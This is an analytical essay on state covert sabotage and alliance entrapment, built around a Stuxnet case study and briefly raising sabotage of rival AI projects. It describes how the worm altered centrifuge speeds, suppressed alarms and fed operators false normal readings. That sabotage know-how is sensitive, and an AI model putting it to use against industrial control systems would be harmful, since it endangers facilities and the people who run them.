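# Covert sabotage of a rival's nuclear or AI program, and the risk of drawing allies into war

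## Entrapment, abandonment and the case for deniable sabotage

In covert sabotage, a government deliberately damages another country's facilities or equipment, or harms its staff, while hiding its role. The best-known campaign targeted Iran's nuclear program. It included Stuxnet, a computer worm that broke uranium-enrichment machines, as well as the killing of Iranian scientists and explosions at the Natanz enrichment plant. Open war followed in 2025 and again in 2026. Some strategists now propose similar operations against a rival's most advanced AI projects.

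Much of the case for sabotage rests on the saboteur's ally, which most accounts leave out. Suppose a government's ally is ready to bomb a rival's program, and the rival would retaliate against both countries. The government may want the program stopped without being drawn into that war. Sabotage that nobody admits to seems to offer a way to do this, because it slows the program, the ally holds off on bombing, and the rival's leaders face no open attack that they must answer.

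### The alliance dilemma

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, by the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1984), gives the standard account of the ally problem. When an ally is in a dispute with an adversary, a state can support the ally or hold back. Firm support raises the risk of entrapment, in which the ally's actions draw the state into a conflict it did not choose. Holding back raises the ally's fear of abandonment, which means having no support when it needs it. Snyder credits both concepts to Michael Mandelbaum's 1981 book on nuclear weapons and international politics.

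Reassuring an ally that fears abandonment can increase its partner's risk of entrapment, because an ally that is sure of support has less reason to be careful and may become more stubborn and aggressive. To restrain it, the partner can threaten to stay out of a war, which Snyder treats as the alliance counterpart of deterring an enemy. The ally may give way, but it may also conclude that it is on its own and had better act while it can.

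Snyder says a state in this position wants to restrain its ally without alienating it, while also deterring the opponent without provoking it. A weak and ambiguous commitment gives the state the most bargaining power over the ally, but a firm and explicit one gives it the most leverage over the opponent. Sending each a different message is risky because diplomatic channels leak. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, tried this in 1914. He eventually warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral, but too late to affect German decisions. Historians still disagree over whether an earlier, clearer stand would have prevented the war.

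Researchers disagree about how often entrapment happens. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research for the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* and reported that scholars had identified no case of American entrapment in war. They defined entrapment narrowly, counting only wars in which the United States fought for a partner that had taken risks because an American commitment emboldened it. Pressures outside this definition, such as concern for America's reputation among its allies, contributed to American wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya.

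That review predates the two wars with Iran. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* (2025) treats the war of June 2025 as a case of entrapment, since Israel struck first and American forces followed. In 2026 War on the Rocks said the same of the later war, based on US secretary of state Marco Rubio's account that Israel was going to attack and the United States could either join in or absorb the retaliation. Rubio's account is probably better evidence about the timing of the American attack than about its cause, since a president who already wanted to hit Iran could also say that an ally had forced the date.

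Still, the optimists' argument applies less well to Israel. Priebe and colleagues found that Washington had tried to limit the danger by writing conditions into its alliances, but War on the Rocks points out that the United States and Israel have no mutual defense treaty that could contain such conditions. Washington is left with other forms of leverage, such as military and economic aid, which it has used on other allies with mixed results.

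### Hiding the sponsor, hiding the act

In a covert operation, the sponsor tries to stay hidden or keep its role deniable, even if everybody sees the effect. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) gives the example of an assassination, where the death is visible but who ordered it is secret. In a clandestine operation, the sponsor wants nobody to notice the operation at all. An anonymous bomb in an enrichment hall is covert. Changing the plant's control software so that the centrifuges (the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) wear out early is clandestine as long as the engineers blame the machines. Once they find the tampering, the operation is no longer clandestine, but it can remain covert for years.

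Plausible deniability protects the sponsor at that stage, because it can deny a part in the act and no one can show that the denial is a lie. The American version dates from 1948, when a National Security Council directive required that operations leave no evident trace of US responsibility and that the government be able to disclaim them if they came to light. The directive listed sabotage among the permitted methods (Wittmer, 2013, *Covert Coercion*).

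Sabotage can serve two purposes, denial and compellence. Denial means making a rival's program fail, whatever the rival decides. It does not refer here to a government denying responsibility. Compellence means using harm or threats to make the rival choose to change course. The same explosion can do both, by destroying machines and by suggesting that more explosions will follow. But denial requires only access and enough damage, while compellence depends on how the rival's leaders interpret the sabotage and whether they change course in response.

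They also need something they can safely give up. Wittmer, whose thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School is mainly about support for insurgents, hypothesizes that covert coercion works better against a state's gains, such as its occupation of a third country, than against a regime's hold on power, where it has little room to concede. Leaders might trade away a nuclear program under pressure if they see it as a bargaining chip, but if they see it as protection against overthrow, each act of sabotage might give them another reason to keep it.

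### How deniable sabotage might limit entrapment

The most direct argument for sabotage is that it takes the place of the ally's open strike. In Snyder's framework, a state restrains its ally by threatening to withhold support, which frightens the ally. With sabotage, the state can instead restrain its ally by damaging the program the ally fears and perhaps by offering it a share in the planning. Stuxnet is the usual example.

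The weakness in this argument is that sabotage may delay the program without delaying the deadline that worries the ally. Suppose the ally expects the rival to move its enrichment machines under a mountain within a year, beyond the reach of the ally's bombs. Delaying enrichment by nine months won't ease that worry unless the digging slows down as well.

Sabotage may also spare the target's leaders public pressure to retaliate. They would look weak if they did not respond to an air raid, but they can call an unexplained fire an accident, promise an inquiry and carry on. If they do not retaliate, there is no war for allies to join. This assumes that the leaders want to avoid a war and have enough control over the news at home to decide how the event is explained.

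A government that wants to help an ally without committing itself in public can secretly supply intelligence or engineering. This shows the ally that it is serious without promising voters or the enemy that it will fight. But the government then has a share in operations it may not control. If the target's leaders blame it for everything the ally does, including actions it never heard about, its secret help could draw it into the war that the help was meant to avoid.

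### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

The political scientist Austin Carson defends the claim about public pressure most fully in *Secret Wars* (2018), a book on covert intervention in foreign wars. Winter-Levy (2019) retells the book's most striking case in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*. In 1951 and 1952 American intelligence agencies concluded that the United States was in effect fighting an air war against the Soviet Union over North Korea. As many as 30,000 Russians were involved, and Soviet pilots were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. Moscow hid this from the world, and so did Washington until it declassified the documents half a century later.

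Carson argues that both governments kept quiet because they wanted the war to stay limited. They worried that hawks at home would demand a response to open combat between the superpowers, and that each side might mistake the other's moves for preparation for a general war. Secrecy kept the hawks in the dark, and because each government could see the other keeping quiet, it also signaled restraint. Carson calls this collusion, though he mostly means tacit cooperation. Goddard (2020), in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, introduced three reviews of the book and Carson's reply. One reviewer, John Schuessler, notes that the theory is right about both the outcome and the process in 12 of the 16 interventions Carson studied.

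Carson himself advises against applying this directly to Natanz. In an interview, E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), he limited the theory to sustained covert campaigns by outside powers in a war that could plausibly grow into a larger one. In peacetime covert action and isolated raids, he said, secrecy often has other motives. Soviet and American pilots were killing each other over a third country, far from either public, whereas sabotage does its damage on the target's own soil, where people nearby may hear the explosion.

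Schuessler argues that the great powers could fight the wars in the book quietly because they could accept losing them, and he would not expect the same behavior in a war over Taiwan. A state that thinks its survival depends on its nuclear program, or on not falling behind in AI, may also be unable to accept losing. Another reviewer, Jessica Weeks, points out that a leader who keeps quiet about a threat risks looking weak or inattentive. Carson's reply, as Goddard prints it, comes closer to the Iranian case. He writes that in the year before June 2020, covert reactions between Iran and the United States could be seen as a wish to calm things down, and overt ones as an invitation to a wider conflict, but he makes the remark in passing and does not support it with a case study.

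If the theory does hold, there is a further risk. Carson told E-International Relations that collusion probably creates a moral hazard, because a state that trusts its rival to keep quiet runs less risk by intervening and so may intervene more. Likewise, an ally that expects the target to tolerate each act of sabotage has less reason to stop at the operations its partner approved, and the partner may not learn the limit of the target's tolerance until the ally has exceeded it.

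### Denied, and widely known

The historians Cormac and Aldrich argue that secrecy is seldom all or nothing, because people can often see who sponsored an operation even when the sponsor doesn't admit it. Many covert operations, including the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961, were obvious but still officially denied. They call this implausible deniability.

By the mid-1960s, British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. An operation was untraceable if at best nobody would suspect Britain and at worst nobody could prove its involvement. It was deniable if there was arguable evidence of British involvement but ministers still found it politically feasible to deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. Britain's covert campaign in Yemen at the time was deniable only in this weak sense. President Nasser of Egypt, whose interests it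 targeted, knew who was running it and sent them a Christmas card.

States deny operations that everyone knows are theirs partly because an admission forces other governments to respond in a way that suspicion alone does not. In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting US-backed forces in Syria, and Cormac and Aldrich credit non-acknowledgement with helping to defuse the crisis. Of their cases, the closest to sabotage is Israel's unacknowledged 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria, which they read as a message to Iran. That message could deter anyone only if Israel's denials were implausible.

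This saves much of the case for deniable sabotage, because the sponsor no longer needs perfect secrecy, only a target that prefers not to make an issue of the sabotage. That preference is harder to rely on as exposure gets easier. Winter-Levy points to commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators such as Bellingcat, which apparently identified the Russian agents sent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. Partly known operations also create rumors. Cormac and Aldrich warn that the resulting uncertainty can help a sponsor in the short run but may raise tension, and the general chance of conflict, in the longer run.

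### The unsigned threat

To compel a rival, a government has to communicate who is doing the harm, what it wants, and that the harm will stop if the rival complies. Deniability makes all of this harder. If Iranian officials cannot tell whether a fire was an accident, Israeli work or American work, they do not know whose demands to meet, and a sponsor that denies the act can hardly promise in public to stop. Sabotage meant to deny a rival a capability does not have this problem, because it can disable a centrifuge without anyone knowing who was responsible.

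A government may sabotage a rival in secret and state its demands openly in negotiations, leaving the rival to connect the two. This can easily fail when allies use the same methods for different aims. One ally may want its explosions to push the rival toward a deal, while another may want the talks to collapse. The rival cannot tell from the explosions alone which outcome was intended.

Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *Covert Communication*, reply that governments understand each other's covert actions better than this suggests. Using declassified records on Soviet and American intervention in Angola and Afghanistan, they found that both the local allies and the rival superpower observed the secret aid and drew conclusions about the sender's resolve. The signal was believable because the sender had spent resources it could not recover and risked escalation by the other side, and because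 its leaders had taken a political risk at home.

O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, finds the cases persuasive but observes that the target could also read each of these signs as weakness. Covert action costs less than open intervention, states often choose it because they fear escalation, and a leader who hides an operation from voters may drop it once they find out. She reports Carson and Yarhi-Milo's answer that if the sender plainly could not have acted in the open, the target compares the covert act with doing nothing, and it looks bold. She doubts that most cases fit this description. In her own count of American attempts at regime change during the Cold War, 66 were covert and 6 overt, and in most of them Washington could have invaded but did not think the stakes worth it.

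Her objection is especially strong against sabotage that substitutes for an air strike. Such sabotage appeals to the worried ally precisely because it avoids the strike, and the target's leaders can see that too. They may reasonably conclude that at least one of the states behind the sabotage badly wants to avoid a war, which gives them a reason not to change course. Sabotage is also harder to interpret than the aid programs in Angola and Afghanistan, which ran for years and grew or shrank in ways the rival could see. According to Cormac and Aldrich, British special forces raids against Indonesia in the 1960s failed to send the intended message because communication inside the Indonesian army was so poor.

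A sponsor can acknowledge an operation afterwards. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) describes American officials disclosing cyber operations against Iran that followed the downing of a drone and an attack on Saudi oil facilities. Open threats are more credible because a government loses credibility if it backs away from them. But a sponsor that acknowledges its role gives up the ambiguity that was meant to let the target stay quiet, and its allies are then aligned with a government that has publicly made it harder for itself to back down.

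### Four questions for each case

Theory does not settle which of these effects is stronger, but asking the same questions about each past operation can help.

- How much delay did the operation buy? The number of machines destroyed is a poor measure. What counts is how far the program fell behind where it would otherwise have been, after repairs and after any speeding-up that the sabotage provoked.
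- Did it restrain an ally? An ally that did not strike may have had other reasons, such as a divided cabinet or bombs too small for the job. The useful evidence is what its leaders were planning before the operation and what they did when its effects wore off.
- Who got the blame? It may fall on the sponsor, on a partner that had no part in the operation, or on nobody. Joseph and Malis (2026), in *Cover Stories*, show that overt action can itself complicate the attribution of covert action, so a government that also acts openly against the target may muddy the answer.
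- What did the target do next? It could concede, or quietly rebuild in a safer place. It could also retaliate, and then it matters a great deal against whom.

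## Stuxnet as a substitute for an Israeli air strike, 2006–2012

In May 2008 Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, reportedly asked President George W. Bush to approve an attack on Iran's nuclear sites, and Bush refused. Israel also asked for several kinds of arms that month. Robert Gates, the US defense secretary, saw the requests as preparation for a strike and advised rejecting all of them (Sobelman 2018, *Restraining an Ally*). He thought that supplying any of the arms would signal American support for a unilateral attack and give a foreign government the initiative over vital American interests.

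Israel asked the United States for bunker-busting bombs to attack the underground plant at Natanz. The plan tentatively involved flying over Iraq to reach it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush denied Israeli plea on Iran hit*, which summarized a January 2009 New York Times report. The White House deflected the requests for the bombs and for permission to fly over Iraq. Bush instead authorized a new covert effort to sabotage Iran's nuclear program, and his administration offered to share more intelligence with Israel about such work. Physics Today's *U.S. thwarted Israeli plan to bomb Iranian nuclear facility* (2009) relays a Washington Post report in which Pentagon officials confirmed that Bush had turned down the request for bombs.

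On June 2, 2008, more than a hundred Israeli aircraft took part in an exercise over the Mediterranean. The fighters flew 862 nautical miles, and Gates noted that the distance from their airfield to Natanz was 860. He read the exercise as a signal that Israel was able and ready to strike. Other American officials did not expect an attack soon, and Israel indicated it would stay with diplomacy for the time being.

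### What Washington offered instead

*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) traces the cyber operation, code-named Olympic Games, to 2006, two years before the Israeli request. This timing complicates the apparent substitution of sabotage for an air strike. In 2006, Iran had just resumed enrichment at Natanz. European governments disagreed about sanctions, and President Bush had little credibility on other countries' weapons after his false claims about Iraq. Vice President Dick Cheney and other hawks urged Bush to consider bombing. The administration reviewed its military options several times and each time concluded that a strike would inflame the region and might not work.

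For years the CIA had slipped faulty parts and designs into Iran's program, including power supplies rigged to blow up, with little effect. General James Cartwright, who had set up a small cyber unit inside US Strategic Command, joined intelligence officials in proposing to attack the computers that ran the centrifuges. Expectations were low, and one participant told Sanger the aim was to "throw a little sand in the gears" and gain time. Bush was skeptical too, but he had few alternatives and approved the plan.

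American programmers at the National Security Agency then wrote the worm with Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. Sanger's sources gave two reasons for involving Israel so closely. The first was that Unit 8200 had technical skill to match the NSA's, and Israel had detailed intelligence about Natanz. The second was that American officials wanted to dissuade Israel from bombing the plant. That required the Israelis to believe the sabotage was working, and several officials said the only way to convince them was to involve them in every part of it.

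If the worm was already operating in 2008, as Sanger reports, Israel had probably joined the operation before or around the time it asked for the bombs. Taking part in the sabotage did not stop it from asking for them. The 2008 offer may have covered a wider set of covert operations, or it may have expanded an existing partnership.

The evidence for who made Stuxnet is stronger than the evidence for why Israel was a full partner. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) points to a separate Washington Post report that also named the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it. The reported motive, preventing an Israeli air strike, comes from officials who spoke to Sanger anonymously, and it makes an act of sabotage look like a way of preventing war. Sobelman accepts that fear of an Israeli strike reportedly played an important part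 but says it was not the only reason. The motive also fits what President Barack Obama, who inherited the operation in 2009, told his aides, which was that if Olympic Games failed, sanctions and diplomacy would have no time to work, and Israel could attack and start a regional war.

### How the worm worked

Natanz had no connection to the Internet, so the attackers needed people to carry their code inside. They relied on engineers and maintenance workers with access to the plant, some of them spies and others unaware that they were carrying it. These people brought in the first versions on memory sticks. Dutch reporters have since identified one of the spies as an engineer allegedly recruited by Dutch intelligence.

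The attackers first planted a small program, called a beacon, in the plant's control computers to map how these connected to the centrifuges and send its findings back to the NSA. This took months. The NSA and Unit 8200 then developed the worm from these findings, and the United States built a replica of part of the plant to test it. Iran's centrifuges followed a Pakistani design, the P-1, and the Americans already owned some P-1s because Libya had surrendered its own in 2003. They spread the tests over several national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear staff would not work out the purpose. Toward the end of Bush's term, officials laid the rubble of a wrecked centrifuge on the conference table in the White House Situation Room.

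The worm changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges, which normally spun at 1,064 revolutions per second. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015), a law-school teaching case, reprints extracts from a later analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group led by the physicist David Albright. In the version the institute thought most relevant, the worm sped the centrifuges up toward 1,410 revolutions per second for 15 minutes and then returned them to normal. About 27 days later it slowed them toward 2 for 50 minutes, brought them back up, waited another 27 days and started again. An earlier version, in use by late 2007, interfered with valves instead.

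At 1,410 revolutions per second, a rotor spins about a third faster than it should. Stress in a spinning cylinder rises with the square of its speed, so the rotor is under about three quarters more stress. The centrifuges may not have had time to reach that speed in 15 minutes, but Albright's institute thought they might break anyway, from the speeds they did reach or from vibration as they sped up and slowed down.

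The attacks were also hard to detect. They took up 65 minutes in every 54 days or so, less than 0.1 percent of the plant's running time. Each one disabled the warnings that should have alerted operators to a change of speed. The worm recorded normal operations for weeks before an attack, and during the attack the control room received signals that everything was fine, so engineers who trusted their screens had no reason to suspect the controls.

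The designers wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or their own incompetence. According to intercepts that the United States later picked up, the failures did mystify them. In an interview in a press release from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sanger said that for the first couple of years Iran did not really know it was under attack. The operation's two purposes conflicted. To fool Iran, it had to break only a few machines at a time, because wholesale destruction would have revealed the sabotage, but it also had to reassure Israel that Iran's nuclear program was being held back. When Bush left office in January 2009, there had been no wholesale destruction, and he had to urge Obama to keep the operation going.

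### A thousand centrifuges

According to almost every account, Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. The figure comes mainly from two sources, which may not describe the same event.

In December 2010, Albright's institute reported that Iran had taken about 1,000 centrifuges out of service and replaced them in late 2009 or early 2010, which implied that they had broken. These machines often broke, but this was more than the institute expected, and it came during a long stretch of poor performance. The institute called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but left questions open, because outsiders did not know how the plant's control system had responded to the attacks. It concluded that Stuxnet had failed if the aim was to destroy every centrifuge in the plant, but that it may have succeeded "at least for a while" if the aim was to break a limited number and set Iran back without being noticed.

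Officials told Sanger that an attack took out nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning, but they placed it in the summer of 2010, a few weeks after the worm had escaped onto computers around the world. That is at least several months after the other reported loss. Iran may have lost a thousand machines twice, or the officials may have combined separate events. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said in November 2010 that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago," which fits the earlier date better. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

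The number of centrifuges removed is not the number wrecked, because Iran may have removed some healthy machines that it no longer trusted. Iran ran its centrifuges in linked groups of 164, and six groups make 984 machines, close to the "just under 1,000" that Sanger reports elsewhere in the same article. When a few machines failed, the Iranians would shut down the whole group and search it for sabotage. Camera images from the plant showed them carting away centrifuges that had seemed to be working well.

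Some of the centrifuges at Natanz would have failed without Stuxnet. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, cite estimates that up to 10 percent would fail in ordinary operation, while the actual rate at Natanz may have been above 20 percent. If both percentages refer to the same plant over the same period, ordinary failures could account for up to half of the losses.

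### From broken machines to lost time

The broken machines by themselves can explain only a short delay. Suppose Iran lost 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges for 12 months. The loss would be 12,000 machine-months of enrichment, which the full plant could do in 2.4 months. If Iran replaced the machines after three months, the loss would fall to 3,000 machine-months, or about 18 days of the plant's output.

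Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's program range from less than a year to two years. The Obama administration internally estimated 18 months to two years. An article posted by the Belfer Center says the attacks probably slowed the program for "only a year or so." Vićić and her coauthors put the delay at less than a year and, citing a 2013 study by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, call the physical effect arguably fairly limited. Skeptics inside and outside the government pointed out to Sanger that enrichment had steadily recovered. By mid-2012 Iran had enough material for five or more weapons if it enriched it further.

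A plant of 5,000 centrifuges would have to lose 90,000 machine-months for lost machines alone to cause an 18-month delay. That is seven and a half times the amount in the example, so the officials must have either overstated their operation's effect or counted other setbacks. Iran shut down groups of centrifuges to look for faults, used up spare parts that it had to buy abroad in secret, and fired people. It may also have put off installing new machines until it understood why the old ones kept breaking. Since Ahmadinejad had talked of 50,000 centrifuges, a pause in expansion could have delayed the program more than the breakages did. Staff also lost faith in their instruments. The UN's nuclear inspectors, the International Atomic Energy Agency, heard that Iran had posted people inside the plant to report by radio what they could see.

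Some of these losses were temporary, and a few may have helped Iran later, since engineers learn a lot about running a plant by taking a failing one apart. The sabotage perhaps delayed enrichment by some months, possibly close to a year if it held back expansion. The estimate of 18 months to two years depends on how fast Iran would have expanded if left alone, which nobody outside Iran knew. It also covers only enrichment. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had suspended major parts of its weapon work after 2003, so a delay at Natanz did not necessarily delay a bomb by the same amount.

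### Sabotage that looks like failure

Vićić and her coauthors think Stuxnet mattered mostly because it made Iran's leaders doubt that their scientists could ever succeed, and less because of the damage it did. They build a game-theoretic model to show how this could work.

In the model, state A wants state B to give up a program. B's true probability of success is *b*, but B sees only a reading of it, such as how well its machines are running. If A does nothing, the reading equals *b*. If A secretly sabotages the program, the reading falls to *b*/(1 + γ), where γ stands for how badly the sabotage distorts it. The model leaves out physical damage. Success is worth *V* to B, and A threatens sanctions that will impose a loss of *S* on B if it carries on. B therefore continues as long as its estimated probability of success, multiplied by *V*, is greater than *S*.

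B does not know whether A is capable of this kind of sabotage. Call the probability it assigns to that *q*. It corrects for the possibility by multiplying its reading by (1 + *q*γ). If A is in fact sabotaging the program, B gives up whenever its true chance of success is below

(*S*/*V*) × (1 + γ)/(1 + *q*γ).

If sabotage were impossible, B would give up only below *S*/*V*. Sabotage makes B give up in cases where it should have continued, and the gap narrows as *q* rises.

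Take an invented case in which the sanctions cost a fifth as much as success is worth, and sabotage cuts the reading in half (γ = 1). If sabotage were impossible, B would give up when its chance of success was below 20 percent. With sabotage possible, the thresholds are these:

| Probability B gives to A being a capable saboteur | B gives up below, if A sabotages | B gives up below, if A does not |
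|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 18% |
| 50% | 27% | 13% |
| 100% | 20% | 10% |

Hidden sabotage makes the sanctions far more effective when B hardly suspects it, but the advantage disappears when B is certain of it, because B then fully corrects its reading. A still cannot stop, because B would go on doubling every reading and would give up only below 10 percent. A therefore has to keep paying for sabotage just to get back to the 20 percent it would have had if nobody had invented the technique. A state that cannot carry out such attacks does worse whenever its rival suspects that it can, so boasting about capabilities it does not have hurts it.

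The published formula probably overstates the benefit a little. It keeps B's suspicion at its starting level even after a bad reading, whereas a careful B would treat that reading as some evidence of sabotage. If all values of *b* are equally likely initially, correcting for this lowers the 36 percent in the first row to about 34. The correction doesn't change the pattern in the table.

A larger difficulty in applying the model to Stuxnet is that the centrifuges did break. If a saboteur can keep breaking them, B's chance of success is actually lower, and learning the cause does not fully restore B's confidence. Iran's leaders would have had to judge whether they could get the attackers out of the plant, which the model does not address.

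Before Stuxnet was exposed, Iran behaved much as the model predicts, blaming its own people and firing some of them. Vićić and her coauthors contrast this with North Korea, whose early missile tests kept failing after Stuxnet had become public. Kim Jong-un reportedly ordered an investigation into whether the United States was sabotaging the launches. He also held rallies for his missile scientists and built them apartment towers, and the program carried on. This fits a leader who expects sabotage and therefore reads less into failed tests. But the comparison only illustrates the model and doesn't test it, because experts disagree over whether the United States seriously tried to sabotage the launches, and Kim could have had plenty of other reasons to keep his scientists happy.

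### Did it help bring Iran to the table?

In 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which limited its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief. Vićić and her coauthors argue that Stuxnet may have helped bring about the deal. Before 2007, they write, Iran had shown little interest in negotiating limits. It became more receptive after the sabotage began, and by late 2010 secret contacts with Washington were developing into a back channel. Stuxnet's exposure came too late to undo this progress, because the talks were by then advancing on their own.

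The chronology in Sobelman's account fits the model less well. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, answered Obama's first letter as president in 2009 but not the second, which proposed direct talks. Oman tried and failed to set up a line to the State Department, and Senator John Kerry was still passing messages through Oman in the first half of 2012. A permanent direct channel opened only in March 2013. Iran had publicly acknowledged the malware more than two years earlier, so by the model's logic most of the self-doubt should have lifted before serious talks began. Iran had also negotiated before the sabotage, since according to Sanger it returned to enrichment in 2006 out of frustration with negotiations.

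Sanctions are the obvious rival explanation. Between December 2011 and March 2012, the United States sanctioned Iran's central bank and oil exports, the European Union imposed an oil embargo, and Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT, the main system for international payments. Iran's crude oil exports eventually fell to 60 percent below their pre-2011 level. In the model, sanctions and hidden sabotage reinforce each other, but the heaviest sanctions came after the sabotage had been exposed.

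The article posted by the Belfer Center suggests that Olympic Games would have discouraged the Iranian elite by showing them that the United States and Israel were deep inside the program and had turned some of the people working on it. The effect in the model, by contrast, requires that the Iranians not know about the sabotage. Both could have happened, the model's effect before 2010 and the other after, but the evidence for either is thin. The same article says it may be years before anyone knows how much sabotage contributed to Iran's decision, and that Iran might have given up the program anyway.

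The dates better fit a more modest claim, that Stuxnet could have helped give Obama the time he wanted for sanctions and diplomacy. Iran lost centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and the toughest sanctions came about two years later. A delay of even several months in between would have made it easier to wait for them, provided that Israel was also willing to wait.

### Did it hold Israel back?

The record of the first few years is consistent with the claim that Stuxnet substituted for an Israeli air strike. Benjamin Netanyahu, who compared Iran to Nazi Germany, returned as prime minister in March 2009 and did not attack. In July 2010 Obama described him as committed to a coordinated approach. Daniel Shapiro found the US and Israeli security establishments still coordinating when he became US ambassador to Israel in 2011.

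But Washington had also refused Israel the bombs and the overflight permission, and the Security Council imposed its strictest sanctions yet on Iran in June 2010. Any of these could have made a strike less likely, and it is hard to separate their effects from that of the sabotage. It is also unclear how serious Israel was about attacking. In 2009 its foreign minister, Avigdor Lieberman, said that Israel would not attack even if sanctions failed. He may have been repeating an official line, since the air force was still rehearsing long-range raids, but his remark makes it harder to argue that the worm alone kept Israel from starting a war.

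The calm ended within months of Shapiro's arrival. In November 2011 Ehud Barak, the Israeli defense minister, said that in probably nine months Iran would enter a "zone of immunity," where an Israeli attack could no longer do enough damage. By then the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and the military had orders to be ready for a strike within 15 days. American intelligence reportedly detected Israeli aircraft probing Iran's airspace. Leon Panetta, who had succeeded Gates as defense secretary, asked for early warning of an attack and did not get it. In February 2012 he said there was a strong likelihood that Israel would strike before June.

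Barak worried that Iran's nuclear program would move beyond the reach of Israeli bombs, and sabotage at Natanz had done nothing to delay that. Iran was hardening and dispersing the program, above all at Fordow, a fortified enrichment plant near the city of Qom. American bombs could still reach such sites after Israel's no longer could. Panetta told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye," while the Americans could deliver the knockout. To Barak, this meant that if Israel let its own option to strike lapse, it would depend on an American president to act, and he told Obama that "we can't be sure our friend will show up." In Snyder's terms, Barak feared abandonment. By helping to write the worm, Washington could show Israel that it was serious about slowing Iran, but it could not prove that it would bomb Fordow if the worm and everything else failed.

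In 2012 the Obama administration fell back on other means of preventing an Israeli strike. American officials publicly questioned whether a strike would succeed, and they let it be known that Israel's own security chiefs opposed one. General Martin Dempsey, the most senior US military officer, said he did not want to be "complicit" in a strike. Senior officials visited Israel every couple of weeks, on the theory that Israel would not attack while the vice president or the national security adviser was on the way. Gary Samore, an Obama adviser, told Sobelman that stopping Israel had in some ways become a more immediate objective than stopping Iran. This suggests that the administration did not think its sabotage had already solved the problem.

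Fear of an Israeli strike faded in September 2012, when Barak privately sent word to Obama that he no longer favored an attack and Netanyahu told the United Nations that the critical stage would come the following spring or summer. Sobelman credits American pressure but notes that Israel may never have intended to attack. Tamir Pardo, then head of the Mossad, was never sure whether the orders he received were serious, though he also thought that a prime minister could not give such orders just as a drill. If Netanyahu and Barak were bluffing, neither sabotage nor pressure did much to prevent a war.

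At least one person close to Netanyahu seems to have been doing more than bluffing. Barak says that in the summer of 2012 a confidant of the prime minister asked what he thought of striking Iran two weeks before the American election, when Obama would feel compelled to support Israel or at least not criticize it. Barak called this setting a political trap for the president. Israel, which had helped write Stuxnet, would have been entrapping its ally in the strict sense of the term.

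Israel's threats to attack also brought results. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, told Sobelman that without the Israeli campaign the heaviest sanctions might have taken another year or so. The Pentagon also sped up work on its largest bunker-busting bomb, partly to reassure Israel that the American military option was real. Sanger's sources say that fear of a strike had earlier helped Israel gain its place in Olympic Games. If they are right, Israeli leaders had seen the threat work twice and had little reason to give it up.

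## Stuxnet's spread, its exposure and Iran's retaliation, 2010–2013

Stuxnet was exposed in the summer of 2010, while the United States and Israel were reportedly still using it. On June 17, VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported an unfamiliar program that spread through a flaw in the way Windows handles shortcut files. Nobody outside the operation knew yet what the program was for. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, a technical study by the American security company Symantec, gives a timeline of how people found out.

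At first Stuxnet looked like ordinary malware, though unusually well made. Microsoft warned its customers on July 16. The attackers had used stolen digital certificates, which vouch for software, to make their code appear to come from the hardware companies Realtek and JMicron. Verisign revoked both certificates within a week. The worm also searched for Siemens industrial software, and on August 6 Symantec reported that it could plant hidden code on the controllers that run machinery, which a thief would have little reason to do. On September 21 Ralph Langner, a German expert on industrial control systems, publicly named Iran's nuclear facilities as the likely target. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Obama ordered Stuxnet cyberattack, reports say. Did it leave US vulnerable?*, he soon suggested that the United States, and probably Israel, had carried out the attack.

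The code alone did not establish who was responsible. Symantec found that the worm would not infect a computer if its settings contained the number 19790509. Read as a date, that is May 9, 1979, when a firing squad in Tehran executed Habib Elghanian, a member of Iran's Jewish community. The number could hint at Israeli authorship, but it could also be a programmer's birthday or a random number. Symantec warned that attackers would naturally want to implicate somebody else, and they could have planted the number for that reason.

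Iranian officials first denied that the worm had hit their enrichment plants, then said they had found and contained it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* quotes Salehi, Iran's atomic energy chief, blaming "Westerners" in November 2010 without naming a country. The following year Iran announced a military cyber unit, and the general in charge of civil defense said the armed forces were ready to fight their enemies online.

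### A hundred thousand computers

By September 29, 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers. Roughly 60 percent were in Iran, and the rest were in more than 150 other countries, with Indonesia and India worst affected. The true total was probably higher, because Symantec was monitoring traffic to the attackers' servers and missed any machine that could not reach them. After August 22 it saw no new infections in Iran, most likely because Iran had blocked the connection.

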